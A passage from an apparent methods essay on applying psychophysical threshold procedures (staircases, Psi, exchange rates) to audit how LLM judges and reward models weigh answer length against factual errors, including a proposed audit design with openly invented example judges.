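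Whether this helps depends on whether the assumed curve is right. Audiffren and Bresciani (2022), in *Model Based or Model Free?*, simulated five procedures on four shapes of curve, two of them unusual. In a yes–no task with 200 trials, Psi's estimates varied least, with a standard deviation of 0.029 on a stimulus scale from 0 to 1, but their average bias was 0.119. Most of that bias came from the unusual curves. The staircase's estimates varied more (0.075) but were less biased (0.026). The staircase did no better with 200 trials than with 100, because its steps never shrink. Audiffren's own search method, which assumes little about the curve, did slightly better than the staircase overall. A staircase can also shrink its steps as the run goes on, which *Small-sample characterization of stochastic approximation staircases in forced-choice adaptive threshold estimation* (2007) found more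 accurate than fixed steps in simulations.

Bayesian methods can save many trials when the assumed curve is correct. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) found that the best variants of Psi were 3.6 times as precise as the method of constant stimuli after 120 trials. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, constant stimuli would need about 13 times as many trials to match that precision.

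### Bias inside the threshold

If a staircase responds only to hits, a cautious observer will appear to have poor sensitivity. *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation* (Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 69 people who reported whether a briefly shown checkerboard contained grey circles. In the classic staircase, the circles were present on every trial. The "bias-free" version added *catch trials*, which had no circles. It ran in blocks of five trials of each kind and lowered the contrast when the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate exceeded 70%.

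Both versions used 200 trials. Each person then did a separate test at each estimated threshold, with circles on half the trials. People scored 71% at the bias-free threshold, close to the target of 70%, and 84% at the classic one. Tarasi and colleagues conclude that classic methods overestimate thresholds.

Much of that gap comes from the definitions. The classic rule aims at a hit rate of 70.7%, and people gave false alarms on 8% of the empty trials. Averaging the 70.7% hit rate with the 92% correct-rejection rate gives 81% correct, so a classic staircase that worked perfectly would miss the 70% target by 11 points. The finding still matters to anyone who treats a hit-based threshold as a measure of sensitivity.

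The new rule doesn't remove bias completely either, because it fixes accuracy rather than d′. For example, an observer with H = .70 and F = .30 has a d′ of 1.05, while a more cautious observer with H = .45 and F = .05 has a d′ of 1.52. The rule would give both the same threshold because both are 70% accurate.

The same weakness affects the ordinary staircase when a judge chooses between two answers shown in random order. Counting right answers averages over the two orders, much as the bias-free rule averages over the two kinds of trial. If a judge has a JND of two errors and no position bias, a two-down, one-up staircase will settle at 1.6 errors. If the judge favours one slot by the equivalent of four errors, the staircase will settle at about 3.5, although the judge is just as sensitive.

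A tester can avoid this by tracking which answer the judge chooses instead of whether the judge is right. The tester keeps answer A in the second slot and defines Δ as how many fewer errors A has than the other answer, so Δ is negative when A has more. One weighted staircase targets the Δ where the judge chooses A 75% of the time, and another targets the Δ for 25%. If they settle at 3 and −1, the point of subjective equality (PSE) is their midpoint, 1, and the JND is half the distance between them, 2.

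Judges that may declare a tie also need catch trials. If the staircase counts only choices of the better answer, a stricter prompt will raise the threshold simply by producing more ties. Pairs of equally good answers in different words would show whether the judge has become more cautious, since a tie is the right response to them. Outside simple programming tasks, it is hard to confirm that two answers are equally good.

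### A slope that comes out too steep

Choosing stimuli from past answers also distorts the fitted curve. Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022), in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs*, derive the bias in the observed success rate at a given stimulus level:

bias = −Cov(T, p̂) / E[T],

where T is the number of trials at that level, p̂ the observed success rate there, and Cov their covariance. In a fixed design T is constant, so the bias is zero.

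For example, a judge might be right 80% of the time at some difference, and the procedure might leave that difference for good after a right answer but try it once more after a wrong one. The observed rate is then 1 with probability .80, ½ with probability .16 and 0 with probability .04, which averages .88. This bias arises because only a wrong first answer gets a second trial, so a lucky right answer is never corrected.

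The opposite happens at small differences, where unlucky starts go uncorrected. The curve comes out too high at the top and too low at the bottom, so its slope is too steep and a JND calculated from it is too small. The midpoint is barely affected. Kristensen and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations with 25 to 100 participants and 25 to 100 trials each, and the bias shrank quickly with more data. The truck study fitted curves to 20 adaptively chosen pairs per driver and setting, well within the range where this bias matters. A short staircase is good for finding one point on the curve, but fixed differences are safer for estimating the slope.

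### Curves that rise and then fall

Every procedure described so far assumes that a larger difference makes a given response more likely. That assumption is reasonable for the number of factual errors but doubtful for length, since a judge may reward some padding and penalise a lot of it.

Suppose a judge prefers the padded version of an answer 85% of the time at 300 extra words but only 45% of the time at 900. A staircase that removes padding after the judge picks the padded version twice in a row, and adds padding whenever it picks the original, would usually go the wrong way from 900 words. The probability of two padded choices in a row is only .45² = .20, so the run keeps adding words until it reaches the longest version available. The tester might conclude that the judge barely responds to length.

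Chopin and colleagues simulated this problem for depth vision, where people can fail because the two eyes' images differ too little or too much. When the fitted curve could only rise, the median bias exceeded 4,000%, so the typical estimate was more than forty times the true threshold. This happened with every method they tried, including constant stimuli. They did not simulate up–down staircases, but those also need a rising curve.

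Allowing for a peak brought the median bias below 5%, but it also made some methods more likely to find a threshold where none existed. When simulated observers answered at random, the method of constant stimuli produced a measurable threshold in 56% to 63% of runs, and standard Psi often did too. The best variants did so in about 4% of runs with 60 trials and 0.15% with 120. Before assuming that a judge's response to length follows an S-shaped curve that always rises, a tester should try a coarse set of fixed differences across the whole range to see whether the preference ever starts to fall.

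### Reward models and judges as observers

Staircases are designed for observers whose answers vary and whose internal evidence is hidden, whereas a reward model gives a repeatable score that can be read directly. If 64 versions of an answer are ordered by increasing padding, bisection halves the remaining range at each step and finds the version whose score overtakes a competitor's in six or seven steps. Scoring all 64 usually takes little enough compute to be practical, and it shows whether the score rises steadily, which bisection assumes.

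Some judges are nearly as transparent. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reads a multimodal model's choices from the scores of its possible response tokens, which give a continuous value as well as a verdict. On a scale of shapes from angular to round, the PSE was 0.73 for a Qwen model and 0.38 for Gemma 3. When a judge answers with a single word, the token scores from one call give the probability that a tester would otherwise have to estimate from many. At a true probability of .70, an estimate from 50 calls would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Token scores are less useful for a judge that reasons before answering, because they depend on the reasoning it produced in that call.

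The best candidate for a staircase is therefore a judge that returns only a verdict and whose verdicts vary between calls. It is less clear how many judges fit this description. Ayyagari found that Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts on repeated calls and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5–10%. On the items where a judge's verdicts varied at all, the flip rate was similar for all judges, at 34–40%. These rates imply that Haiku's verdicts varied on about one item in 200 and Sonnet's on roughly one in five.

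On a single item, a judge as steady as Haiku has a curve that is almost a step function. If it is always right at a difference of four errors and always wrong at three, the two-down, one-up rule keeps repeating the same cycle: right at four, right at four, wrong at three. The reversals alternate regularly between three and four because of the staircase's step size, so their regularity isn't evidence of a precise estimate, and more trials would add no information.

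The practical case for staircases is also weaker with models. A judge does not tire, and it does not learn between calls if each call starts afresh. A tester can send a thousand fixed comparisons at once, whereas a staircase needs each verdict to choose the next pair. The calls a staircase saves matter most when each one is expensive, as with a large judge that reasons at length.

### Steps that text may not provide

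A staircase also needs stimuli in fine, ordered steps. Sound levels and image contrasts can be varied this way, but rewritten answers rarely form such steps. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) built ladders of graded statements to test language models' preferences, then checked whether the steps were in a clear order. Of 146 ladders, 123 passed a test that required ordering pairs of steps with at least 95% accuracy, 109 passed a test that required the exact ranking, and only 100 passed all three of the paper's checks. Each ladder had about seven steps made of short statements, and full-length answers would probably be harder to arrange in order.

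One badly ordered step can distort a staircase's result. If the pair labelled "three errors" is really easier than the pair labelled "four errors", the run will move down when it should move up, and the reversals will cluster around the faulty pair. When the differences are fixed in advance, the same fault appears as a kink in the plotted proportions.

Steps can also be too coarse. On the checklist ladder, two of the three judges were right at least 94% of the time at a gap of one requirement. A staircase would drop to that gap and stay there, because at a gap of zero neither answer is better. It would return the same upper limit on the threshold as the fixed design.

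### One curve from many items

Even with good ladders, each item has its own threshold. If the tester draws a new item on every trial, the staircase follows the average of the items' psychometric curves, which is flatter than any of them.

Suppose the judge chooses A on item i with probability Φ((Δ − μᵢ)/0.5), where μᵢ is the item's own PSE and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The within-item spread is 0.5. If the μᵢ are normally distributed around m with a standard deviation of 1.2, the pooled curve is

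Φ((Δ − m)/√(0.5² + 1.2²)) = Φ((Δ − m)/1.3).

| Distance from the PSE | A chosen, single item | A chosen, pooled items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 65% |
| 1 | 98% | 78% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 94% |

For these curves, the JND is 0.67 times the spread, so it is 0.34 within an item and 0.88 in the pooled data. Pooling therefore overstates the within-item JND by a factor of 1.3/0.5 = 2.6, and running more trials would not reduce this bias.

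The pooled figure predicts how often a difference of a given size will decide the verdict in a mixed set of questions, which may be what a benchmark's designer wants to know. But it can't show that the judge has trouble detecting the difference. Two judges could have identical pooled curves even if one gives inconsistent verdicts on every item and the other is perfectly consistent on each item but has thresholds that vary between items.

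A tester can separate the two spreads by running a staircase on each item, or repeating several fixed differences on each item and fitting a model in which every item has its own threshold. Kristensen and colleagues fitted such a model to their simulated participants, who correspond to items here. The staircase still made the estimated slope too steep, but by less than in the simulations where all participants shared one curve.

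### The nearest existing experiments

No published study appears to have run a staircase on a reward model or an LLM judge, but researchers have run them on other artificial observers. *Prediction of progressive lens performance from neural network simulations* (2021) tested an image classifier on a standard eye test through simulated spectacle lenses. The classifier had to report the direction of the gap in a ring, and an adaptive procedure changed the gap's size after each answer. Each run had 30 trials, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times to even out fluctuations.

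Osses and Varnet also tested an artificial listener, a model of human hearing that compares each sound with stored templates of "aba" and "ada". They used the same 36 sets of noises as for the twelve people, with 4,000 sounds in each set. Because every trial had fresh noise, even a listener with fixed rules could answer differently at the same speech level. A judge's answers vary for the same reason when it is tested on many different texts, so the pooling problem arises again.

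Work on language models that take images as input has used fixed stimulus levels. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they could see a pattern in noise images at 160 levels of contrast, using 25 wordings of the question. The threshold, the contrast at which a model said "yes" half the time, depended heavily on the wording. Some of that dependence may be a shift in criterion. The fitted curve has to pass through zero at zero contrast, so it has no term for false alarms, and a wording that made a model more likely to say "yes" regardless of contrast would be mistaken for higher contrast sensitivity.

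*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive search with an LLM judge, but the judge was the measuring instrument rather than the model being tested. The study pushed a model off topic by strengthening single features in its internal activations. For each feature, it used *probabilistic bisection*, which tolerates noisy answers, to find the strength at which the judge's average score for the model's first attempts was 30 out of 100. The thresholds differed widely between features. They were also hard to estimate precisely, because most attempts were either on topic or completely derailed, and few scored near 30.

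*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measures judges' thresholds without an adaptive procedure. It uses an existing set of scores to estimate how good an answer must be before a judge gives it at least a 3, at least a 4, and so on. It also estimates the quality scale from those scores. Stretching or shifting that scale doesn't change the item response model's predictions, so a threshold of 0.8 can't be translated into a number of factual errors.

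The closest relative of a staircase for language models is Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) describe in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. It looks for test items that a given model passes about half the time, in four areas that include following instructions and resisting a user's pressure to change a correct answer. The underlying formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry rule:

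P(pass) = σ(θ − b),

where θ is the model's ability and b the item's difficulty. An item is most informative where the two are equal.

To find items that the model passes about half the time, the search combines a plain request with up to three additions that make it harder, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection. It gives each combination a reward of 1 − 2|p̂ − .5|, where p̂ is the observed pass rate. The search shifts towards more additions when the model passes too easily and towards fewer when it fails too often. A staircase adjusts difficulty in the same way, but this search also has to learn which requests and additions work.

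Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on nine models and then calibrated the items with all nine. The predicted pass rates were mostly close to 50% but ranged from 35% to 83%, depending on the model and the area. Stronger models received harder items, with rank correlations of .90 to .97. They also gave five new models a quick adaptive test on the existing items. When a model's ability was within the range of the original nine, the test's estimate differed from the full item bank's by 0.13 to 0.24 units on average. An error of 0.24 changes a predicted pass rate of 50% by about 6 points. Outside that range, the average error reached 0.74, or about 18 points. The procedure generates new items in that case.

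The method measures whether a model passes an item, whereas an audit of a judge would measure which answer the judge prefers. The method's difficulty scale also comes from the results of other models. Two items of equal difficulty may have nothing else in common, so the distance between two models on this scale can't be converted into a number of extra words or missing facts.

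## Design of a threshold audit for length against factual accuracy

To report a judge's thresholds in extra words and factual errors, a tester needs pairs of answers that differ by known amounts of each. The tester also needs people's choices on the same pairs, because a judge's response to length is hard to interpret without a standard for comparison. No published study appears to combine such pairs with people's choices. The audit described here combines them, but it is a proposal, and its judges, people and results are invented except where a study is named.

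### Two judges with different thresholds and the same priorities

Suppose a judge chooses between answers A and B to the same question. Let ΔF be how many fewer factual errors A has, and let ΔL be how many times B's length must double to reach A's length, so ΔL = log₂(length of A / length of B). The simplest model adds the two effects:

ln[P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)] = w_F·ΔF + w_L·ΔL.

The weight w_F is the change in the log-odds from one error, and w_L is the change from one doubling of length. The JND for either feature is ln 3 divided by its weight. The *exchange rate*, w_F / w_L, is the number of doublings that offset one error. If B has one more error than A and is longer by that number of doublings, the log-odds are zero and the judge chooses each answer half the time.

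| | Weight per error | Weight per doubling | JND, errors | JND, doublings | Exchange rate, doublings per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 2.75 | 3 |
| Judge 2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 1.37 | 3 |
| People | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 11.0 | 15 |

For both judges, padding an answer from 150 words to 1,200 offsets one error. A test of length alone would make Judge 2 look more biased, because it responds to half as much extra length as Judge 1, and a test of errors alone would make it look like the better judge. The two could be the same model at different temperatures, because halving the temperature of a judge that replies with one word doubles its log-odds.

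A low threshold for length therefore does not show that a judge relies on length at the expense of accuracy. Conflict trials can show this if people also judge the same pairs. The next table shows how often the more accurate answer wins when the other answer has one more error and is the same length or longer.

| Length of the less accurate answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 77% | 92% | 82% |
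| 2 times | 69% | 83% | 80% |
| 4 times | 60% | 69% | 79% |
| 8 times | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 16 times | 40% | 31% | 75% |

Judge 2's results appear close to human results at double length, but it does worse than Judge 1 at sixteen times the length. The audit needs conflict trials at several lengths because a trial at only one can mislead as badly as a single-feature test.

The human figures of 11 and 15 doublings per error are extrapolations. Eleven doublings would turn a 150-word answer into one of about 300,000 words. The figures mean only that length hardly affected people's choices in the range tested.

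Comparing accuracies does not solve the problem either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. When the answers differ by one error and one doubling of length, that difference is 14 points for Judge 1 and 13 for Judge 2. With three doublings it is 42 and 49 points, so the judges' order reverses even though their exchange rates are equal. Overall accuracy also depends on the share of conflict trials in the test. In the same study, judges of answers about images scored above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but only slightly above chance when it was wrong in 50%.

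Political scientists have seen a similar gap between single features and trade-offs. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles that vary in several attributes, such as an immigrant's skills and country of origin. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) found that language models standing in for the participants matched fairly well how often people chose each attribute, but not how people combined attributes in individual choices.

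### Existing conflict trials with one error and one length

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment to this audit in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They had GPT-4o expand 2,092 correct answers into short explanations and write a flawed counterpart to each with one planted error. They then padded each flawed answer to about twice its length. Seven judges saw the pairs in both orders. To count as robust to length, a judge had to choose the correct answer both before and after the padding.

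Pass rates on 245 hard items ranged from 10.6% for GPT-4o-mini to 84.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o-mini's rate is weak evidence about length, because the model chose the correct answer only 12.5% of the time when the planted error was a false fact, so it usually failed before any padding was added. Llama-3.3-70B's results are more informative. It passed 73.9% of items when the change was a more polished style, a test that also required a correct choice on the plain version, but only 32.2% when the change was padding. If both figures cover the same items, padding alone turned at least 41.7% of its verdicts from right to wrong. One doubling of length or less was enough to offset many of these subtle errors.

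Li and colleagues selected the 245 items because at least one of the seven judges had erred on them, so the percentages do not describe performance on ordinary questions. On the full set, most judges exceeded 90% on most measures. The experiment used only one size of error and one amount of padding, so it does not give a threshold. It also has no human choices on the same pairs to compare the judges with.

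### Declaring the intended quality

The audit starts with a written definition of accuracy, because the obvious definitions treat padding differently. Adding harmless remarks to an answer leaves the number of false statements unchanged but lowers the number per hundred words, so a judge using the second measure would be right to choose the padded answer. The example here uses the number of false statements that a reader could check.

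Missing information needs a separate ladder from invented facts, because a ladder that mixed the two could give the same threshold to a judge that overlooks omissions and a judge that overlooks inventions. Li and colleagues report that the judges best at catching invented facts tended to be the worst at noticing an omitted qualification, with a rank correlation of −.86 across the seven judges. Their figures for the 245 hard items alone give a much weaker correlation of about −.25.

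The tester also states how much length should affect the judgment. In this audit, extra words that add no claims should have no effect, and the prompts include no request for a long or short answer.

### Building the two ladders

For each of 200 questions, the tester prepares a 150-word answer with six checkable claims, then makes versions with none, one, two or four of the claims replaced by false ones. Each version keeps the errors from the previous one and adds more. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) provides prompts for this kind of substitution, which have a model write fluently as if a false answer were true. The tester needs to change their length instructions, because the prompt for the correct version asks for two to five sentences and the prompt for the false version asks for exactly one, so the answers would differ in length as well as accuracy.

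Each of these answers then has versions of 150, 300, 600 and 1,200 words. The padding restates the question, repeats earlier points and adds general remarks, but makes no new claims. The same model rewrites every version, including the shortest, for the same reason that Reber and colleagues rewrote twice.

Steps of equal ratio suit length if a judge responds to percentage differences, as Weber's law predicts. The way language models represent numbers gives this some support. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between models' internal states for numbers from 1 to 1,000. Logarithmic spacing fitted these distances better than linear in all the layers of main interest. In Llama-3-8B's best layers, it explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14–32% for linear spacing.

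The models' behaviour was less uniform when they had to say which of two quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger. Llama needed a difference of about 20% and Qwen-2.5-7B about 18%, both within the human range, although both estimates are very uncertain. Mistral-7B needed 53%, and the absolute difference predicted its answers better than the ratio did. When Cacioli altered the internal states directly, changes to the layers with the clearest logarithmic structure had almost no effect on the answers.

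Logarithmic steps are only a reasonable first guess, because a judge receives the text of each answer rather than its word count. The audit can test them by comparing answers of 150 and 300 words, and answers of 600 and 1,200 words. If each doubling has the same effect, the longer answer should win equally often in both comparisons. If the judge responds to the number of extra words, the effect of length on the log-odds of the longer answer winning should be four times as large in the second comparison.

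Before any judge sees the answers, an independent checker counts the errors and claims in every version to confirm that only the intended features changed. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) meant to destroy the links between variables in computer code and test whether a model still recovered sensible names. The first version of the procedure left 100% of those links intact, and a full draft reported results based on it. Forty lines of code that measured what had been removed revealed the fault. A similar fault would occur here if the model used to pad the answers added one new true fact per paragraph, because the longer answers would then also contain more information.

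### Why people and judges should choose, not rate

Scores from judges and people are hard to compare directly because each rater uses the scale differently, though scoring each answer once would take less work than measuring thresholds. Asjad had Claude Haiku 4.5 and one volunteer rate 20 pairs of raw and cleaned-up code from 1 to 5 for overall usefulness. Their ratings had a rank correlation of .77, which would usually count as good agreement. But the average gap between raw and cleaned-up code was 1.25 points in the volunteer's ratings and 3.45 in the judge's, which is 2.8 times as large. Most of the disagreement was about the raw code, which the volunteer rated 3.00 on average and the judge 1.30.

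The judge exaggerated the gap by a factor of 1.1 for comments, 1.4 for naming and about 2.3 for structure. If it were only stretching the scale, these factors would be equal, so its priorities may also differ from the volunteer's. This evidence is weak because the volunteer had no experience with this kind of code and, when rating four pairs again, gave the same score only 25% of the time.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* reports a related mismatch on a larger scale. It measures the gap in typical estimated quality between items given the top score and items given the bottom score, then divides the judge's gap by people's. The ratio exceeded 1 in 136 of 140 combinations of judge and criterion and reached 4.40 for one judge of edited images. Part of this may come from how raters use the scale, since a judge that gives top and bottom scores only to extreme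 items will have a wide gap even if it detects the same differences as people.

The study's distinction between two kinds of mismatch is more useful for the audit. On a summarisation task, the judges' estimated quality rose steadily with people's scores but at a different rate, which the study calls a calibration mismatch. On an image-editing task, the judges' estimated quality levelled off or fell as people's scores rose, which suggests that the judges were assessing something different from what people were. Judges 1 and 2 differ from each other only in calibration, because one judge's weights are a multiple of the other's, but both differ from people in priorities. The published method applies only to ratings, but the exchange rate can be used to make a similar distinction for choices.

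Ratings also depend on what else is in the prompt. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They do not claim that models feel anything. They fitted curves in which the rating grows as a power ρ of the amount. When each amount came in its own prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37 across nine models, so ratings for small and large wins barely differed. For the two models that also rated all the amounts together, ρ rose from below about 0.2 to between 0.87 and 0.98. Making a win ten times larger then multiplied its rating by seven to ten, compared with about 1.5 when each amount had its own prompt.

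Part of this change may have occurred because the models answered with a single list. But ρ also rose, to between 0.34 and 0.56, when the models rated amounts one at a time with their earlier ratings in view. A JND calculated from separate scores could therefore be several times too large for a judge that compares answers side by side. The models' ratings did not reliably predict their choices between gambles better than the sums of money did, so weights inferred from ratings can't replace weights estimated from choices.

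### People as the standard

Human thresholds have to be measured on the same pairs as the judges' thresholds, because people and judges find different cases difficult. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 small open-weight judges on 1,600 news summaries. It counted a case as hard when ratings remained far from those predicted by the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and the criterion. On consistency (whether a summary's facts match its source), 74.7% of cases were hard for the judges and 50.8% for people. On coherence, 34.8% were hard for the judges and 57.3% for people.

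Even among expert raters and judges with at least 7 billion parameters, estimates of quality correlated at .69, but estimates of difficulty correlated at only .09. A human threshold taken from another set of questions could therefore be wrong for these questions, even if judges and people agree well on average.

Some studies already compare people and LLM judges feature by feature on the same pairs. In *DSArena* (2026), people and three LLM judges chose between data analyses by AI agents in 500 comparisons. People chose the analysis with more files 64.9% of the time, and the judges did so 71.7% of the time. These rates show a difference in preference, but not how much of some other quality people or judges would give up for more files, because an analysis with more files may also be better in other ways.

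People also misjudge accuracy, and length may affect their judgments too. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, showed 24 people 15 reasoning problems, each with a chatbot's solution, and asked whether the solution was right. Participants rejected 25% of wrong solutions when they were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. These rates, combined with how often participants wrongly rejected correct solutions, give a d′ of about −0.1 for short solutions, 1.0 for medium ones and 0.3 for long ones.

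Only seven solutions were wrong, two or three of each length, so the errors in the medium ones may have been easier to spot. Even so, the low rates are a reason not to use hurried readers as the standard for accuracy. In the audit, people may look up facts but do not know which claims the tester changed. The analysis uses the share of people who chose each answer rather than the majority vote, because votes on length can be almost evenly split, as they were for Bharadwaj and colleagues.

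### Trials

Every trial is a forced choice, which avoids a separate criterion for declaring ties. Each question supplies 15 comparisons:

| Type of trial | Difference between the answers | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 1, 2 or 4 errors, same length | 3 |
| Length only | 2, 4 or 8 times as long, same errors | 3 |
| Conflict | 1 or 2 errors against 2, 4 or 8 times the length | 6 |
| Aligned | 1 error fewer and 2 or 8 times as long | 2 |
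| Identical answers | None | 1 |

The aligned trials keep accuracy from being correlated with brevity across the test. Pairs of identical answers, which contain ordinary text rather than blanks, measure the preference for the first or second slot. All pairs appear in both orders, but swapping two identical answers produces the same input, so the second call for those pairs measures only variation between repeated calls.

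Trials where the two answers are almost equally attractive give the most information about the exchange rate. In the gambling study, each trial offered a sure amount or a gamble with only gains or only losses. Marks and Vollberg drew half the sure amounts from within 20% of the gamble's average value and set a fifth to make the choice clearly easier. A tester can similarly estimate the weights from 20 pilot questions, then add conflict trials near the point where those weights predict the answers are equally attractive. Using new questions for the main test avoids the slope bias of adaptive designs.

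### A model with effects that vary by question

The analysis adds three things to the simple formula. For question i, with ΔF and ΔL now comparing the first answer shown with the second,

ln[P(first chosen) / P(second chosen)] = γ + (w_F + uᵢ)·ΔF + (w_L + vᵢ)·ΔL.

Here γ is the position bias, and uᵢ and vᵢ are question i's deviations from the average weights. Without them, pooling across questions would flatten the curves and overstate the precision. The model can also account for a preference for one answer's wording by including a term for each pair that changes sign when the answers swap places.

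*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* fitted a related model to GPT-4's verdicts on the MT-Bench benchmark. One standard deviation of extra length added 0.163 to the log-odds of winning (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268). This estimate can't be converted into an exchange rate between length and factual errors, because the model gives each chatbot a single overall ability and does not count errors. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges using models with varying effects and found a length bias in all but Skywork. It points out that a judge's agreement with people can hide such differences.

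For a reward model, the tester can skip the choices and fit the scores directly. Four error levels at four lengths make 16 answers per question, or 3,200 scores for 200 questions. The exchange rate is the effect of one error on the score divided by the effect of one doubling of length, so the arbitrary scale of the scores cancels out.

### From results to conclusions

| Only errors differ | Only length differs | Conflict trials | Conclusion |
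|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate answer wins | Choices split evenly | More accurate answer wins at every length | Follows the intended quality |
| Choices split evenly | Longer answer wins | Longer answer wins | Follows the proxy feature |
| More accurate answer wins | Longer answer wins | Winner depends on the amount of padding | Follows both, so compare the exchange rate with people's |
| Choices split evenly | Choices split evenly | Choices split evenly | Insensitive to both at these sizes |

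"Split evenly" must mean that the whole interval lies close to 50%, for example between 45% and 55%. If the shorter answer wins the length-only trials, the judge has the opposite bias, as do several recent reward models.

Judges 1 and 2 belong in the third row, each with an exchange rate one-fifth of people's. A judge could also realistically fall in the first row. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an LLM system that scores written answers in an assessment and found that meaningless padding did not affect its scores. Testers should therefore measure a judge's response to length before correcting for it.

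A judge that splits evenly on the error ladder may give accuracy no weight, or it may lack the facts needed to detect the errors. Repeating those trials with the correct facts listed in the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations. If the judge then starts choosing the more accurate answer, the even split was due to missing facts.

### Setting bounds and counting calls

The tester sets the equivalence bounds before seeing any results. The exchange rate is unstable for people because it divides by their length weight, which is near zero. The bound therefore works better on the inverse of the exchange rate, the number of errors that one doubling of length offsets, which is 0.33 for both judges and 0.07 for people. If the tester accepts a difference of at most 0.10, an acceptable judge would differ from people by no more than 0.3 errors over the three doublings tested.

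The next table gives approximate 95% intervals for Judge 1's exchange rate under three designs, assuming the weights vary between questions with standard deviations of 0.6 per error and 0.4 per doubling.

| Questions | Calls per comparison | Total calls | Interval for an exchange rate of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 (both orders) | 3,000 | 2.3 to 3.8 |
| 100 | 12 (both orders, three prompts, two repeats) | 18,000 | 2.4 to 3.8 |
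| 200 | 4 (both orders, two repeats) | 12,000 | 2.5 to 3.5 |

Making six times as many calls on the same 100 questions barely narrows the interval. The third design costs less than the second and is more precise. It can still cover three prompts if each is used on a third of the questions, though this gives a rougher check on wording than using every prompt on every question.

Human choices take longer to collect than the judge's. If each question contributes five of its 15 comparisons, chosen to cover every type, and three people judge each comparison, the audit needs 3,000 human choices. At four minutes each, that is 200 hours. With these numbers, the difference between Judge 1 and people would be 0.27 errors per doubling, with a 95% interval from about 0.19 to 0.34, well outside the bound. A judge with exactly the same weights as people would pass the equivalence test about 84% of the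 time. Differences between people would widen these intervals, so the final sample may need to be larger.

Simulating the whole analysis beforehand would show whether the judge can pass at all. Asjad registered a criterion of p < .05 for a test on five pairs, which cannot produce a p-value below .0625. When that study repeated part of its experiment from identical inputs, every verdict on a registered hypothesis stayed the same, but the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect rose by 44%, from 0.039 to 0.056. Rerunning part of a judge audit would similarly show whether its stated precision holds beyond one run.

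### Objections to the design

*Factual errors have no natural unit.* A wrong date and a wrong drug dose each count as one error, and even errors of the same type differ. Li and colleagues found that flawed answers were up to 40 percentage points harder for judges when Claude wrote them instead of GPT-4o, although both sets had the same subtlety rating. An exchange rate of 3 therefore applies to this ladder, not to errors in general.

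The comparison with people still holds after a change of unit if the change affects everyone equally. If more obvious errors doubled every weight for accuracy, Judge 1's exchange rate would rise from 3 to 6 and people's from 15 to 30, still five times as high. The comparison would fail if the new errors were obvious to people but not to the judge. Cong and colleagues' findings on difficulty make that a real possibility, so the tester should report results for each type of error separately. The bound of 0.10 applies only to the ladder for which the tester set it.

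In ordinary answers, length often carries information, so a judge trained on them may have learned a useful rule by favoring longer ones. The padding is designed to remove that information, so the audit shows what the judge does when the rule fails, not whether the rule is bad on average. A third ladder, which lengthens answers with true and relevant claims, would help to separate a preference for useful content from a preference for length. A judge that rewards these additions but not padding has no length problem, while one that rewards both equally is probably responding to length itself.

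*The features may interact.* Padding could hide an error without otherwise making the answer more likely to win. Suppose a judge gives length no weight, but its weight per error falls from 1.2 to 0.3 when the flawed answer is long. The more accurate answer would then win only 57% of conflict trials instead of 77%, which would look like a preference for length. But hiding an error cannot push the more accurate answer's win rate below 50%. If the longer, less accurate answer wins more than half the time after averaging over both orders, something about the padding must make the judge more likely to choose it.

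The length-only trials provide another check, as would extra trials in which both answers have 1,200 words and differ by one error. The corresponding term in the model multiplies ΔF by the pair's average length. The more familiar product of ΔF and ΔL would not work because it keeps its sign when the two answers swap places, while the log-odds must change sign.

*A feature's weight may change with its level.* A fourth error may matter less than a first, and in Zhao, Cai and colleagues' curves, reward seems to rise with length mainly among short answers. A single exchange rate between length and errors would then average over different trade-offs. The tester can instead report the length at which choices split evenly for each number of errors. If three doublings of length offset one error and four offset two, offsetting the second error takes only one more doubling.

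For the same judge, less padding might offset an error at the shortest lengths, while at the longest, no amount of padding might do so. Fitting a separate weight to each step would show this, but would also widen the intervals. If the separate weights differ clearly, the tester should report them and drop the single exchange rate.
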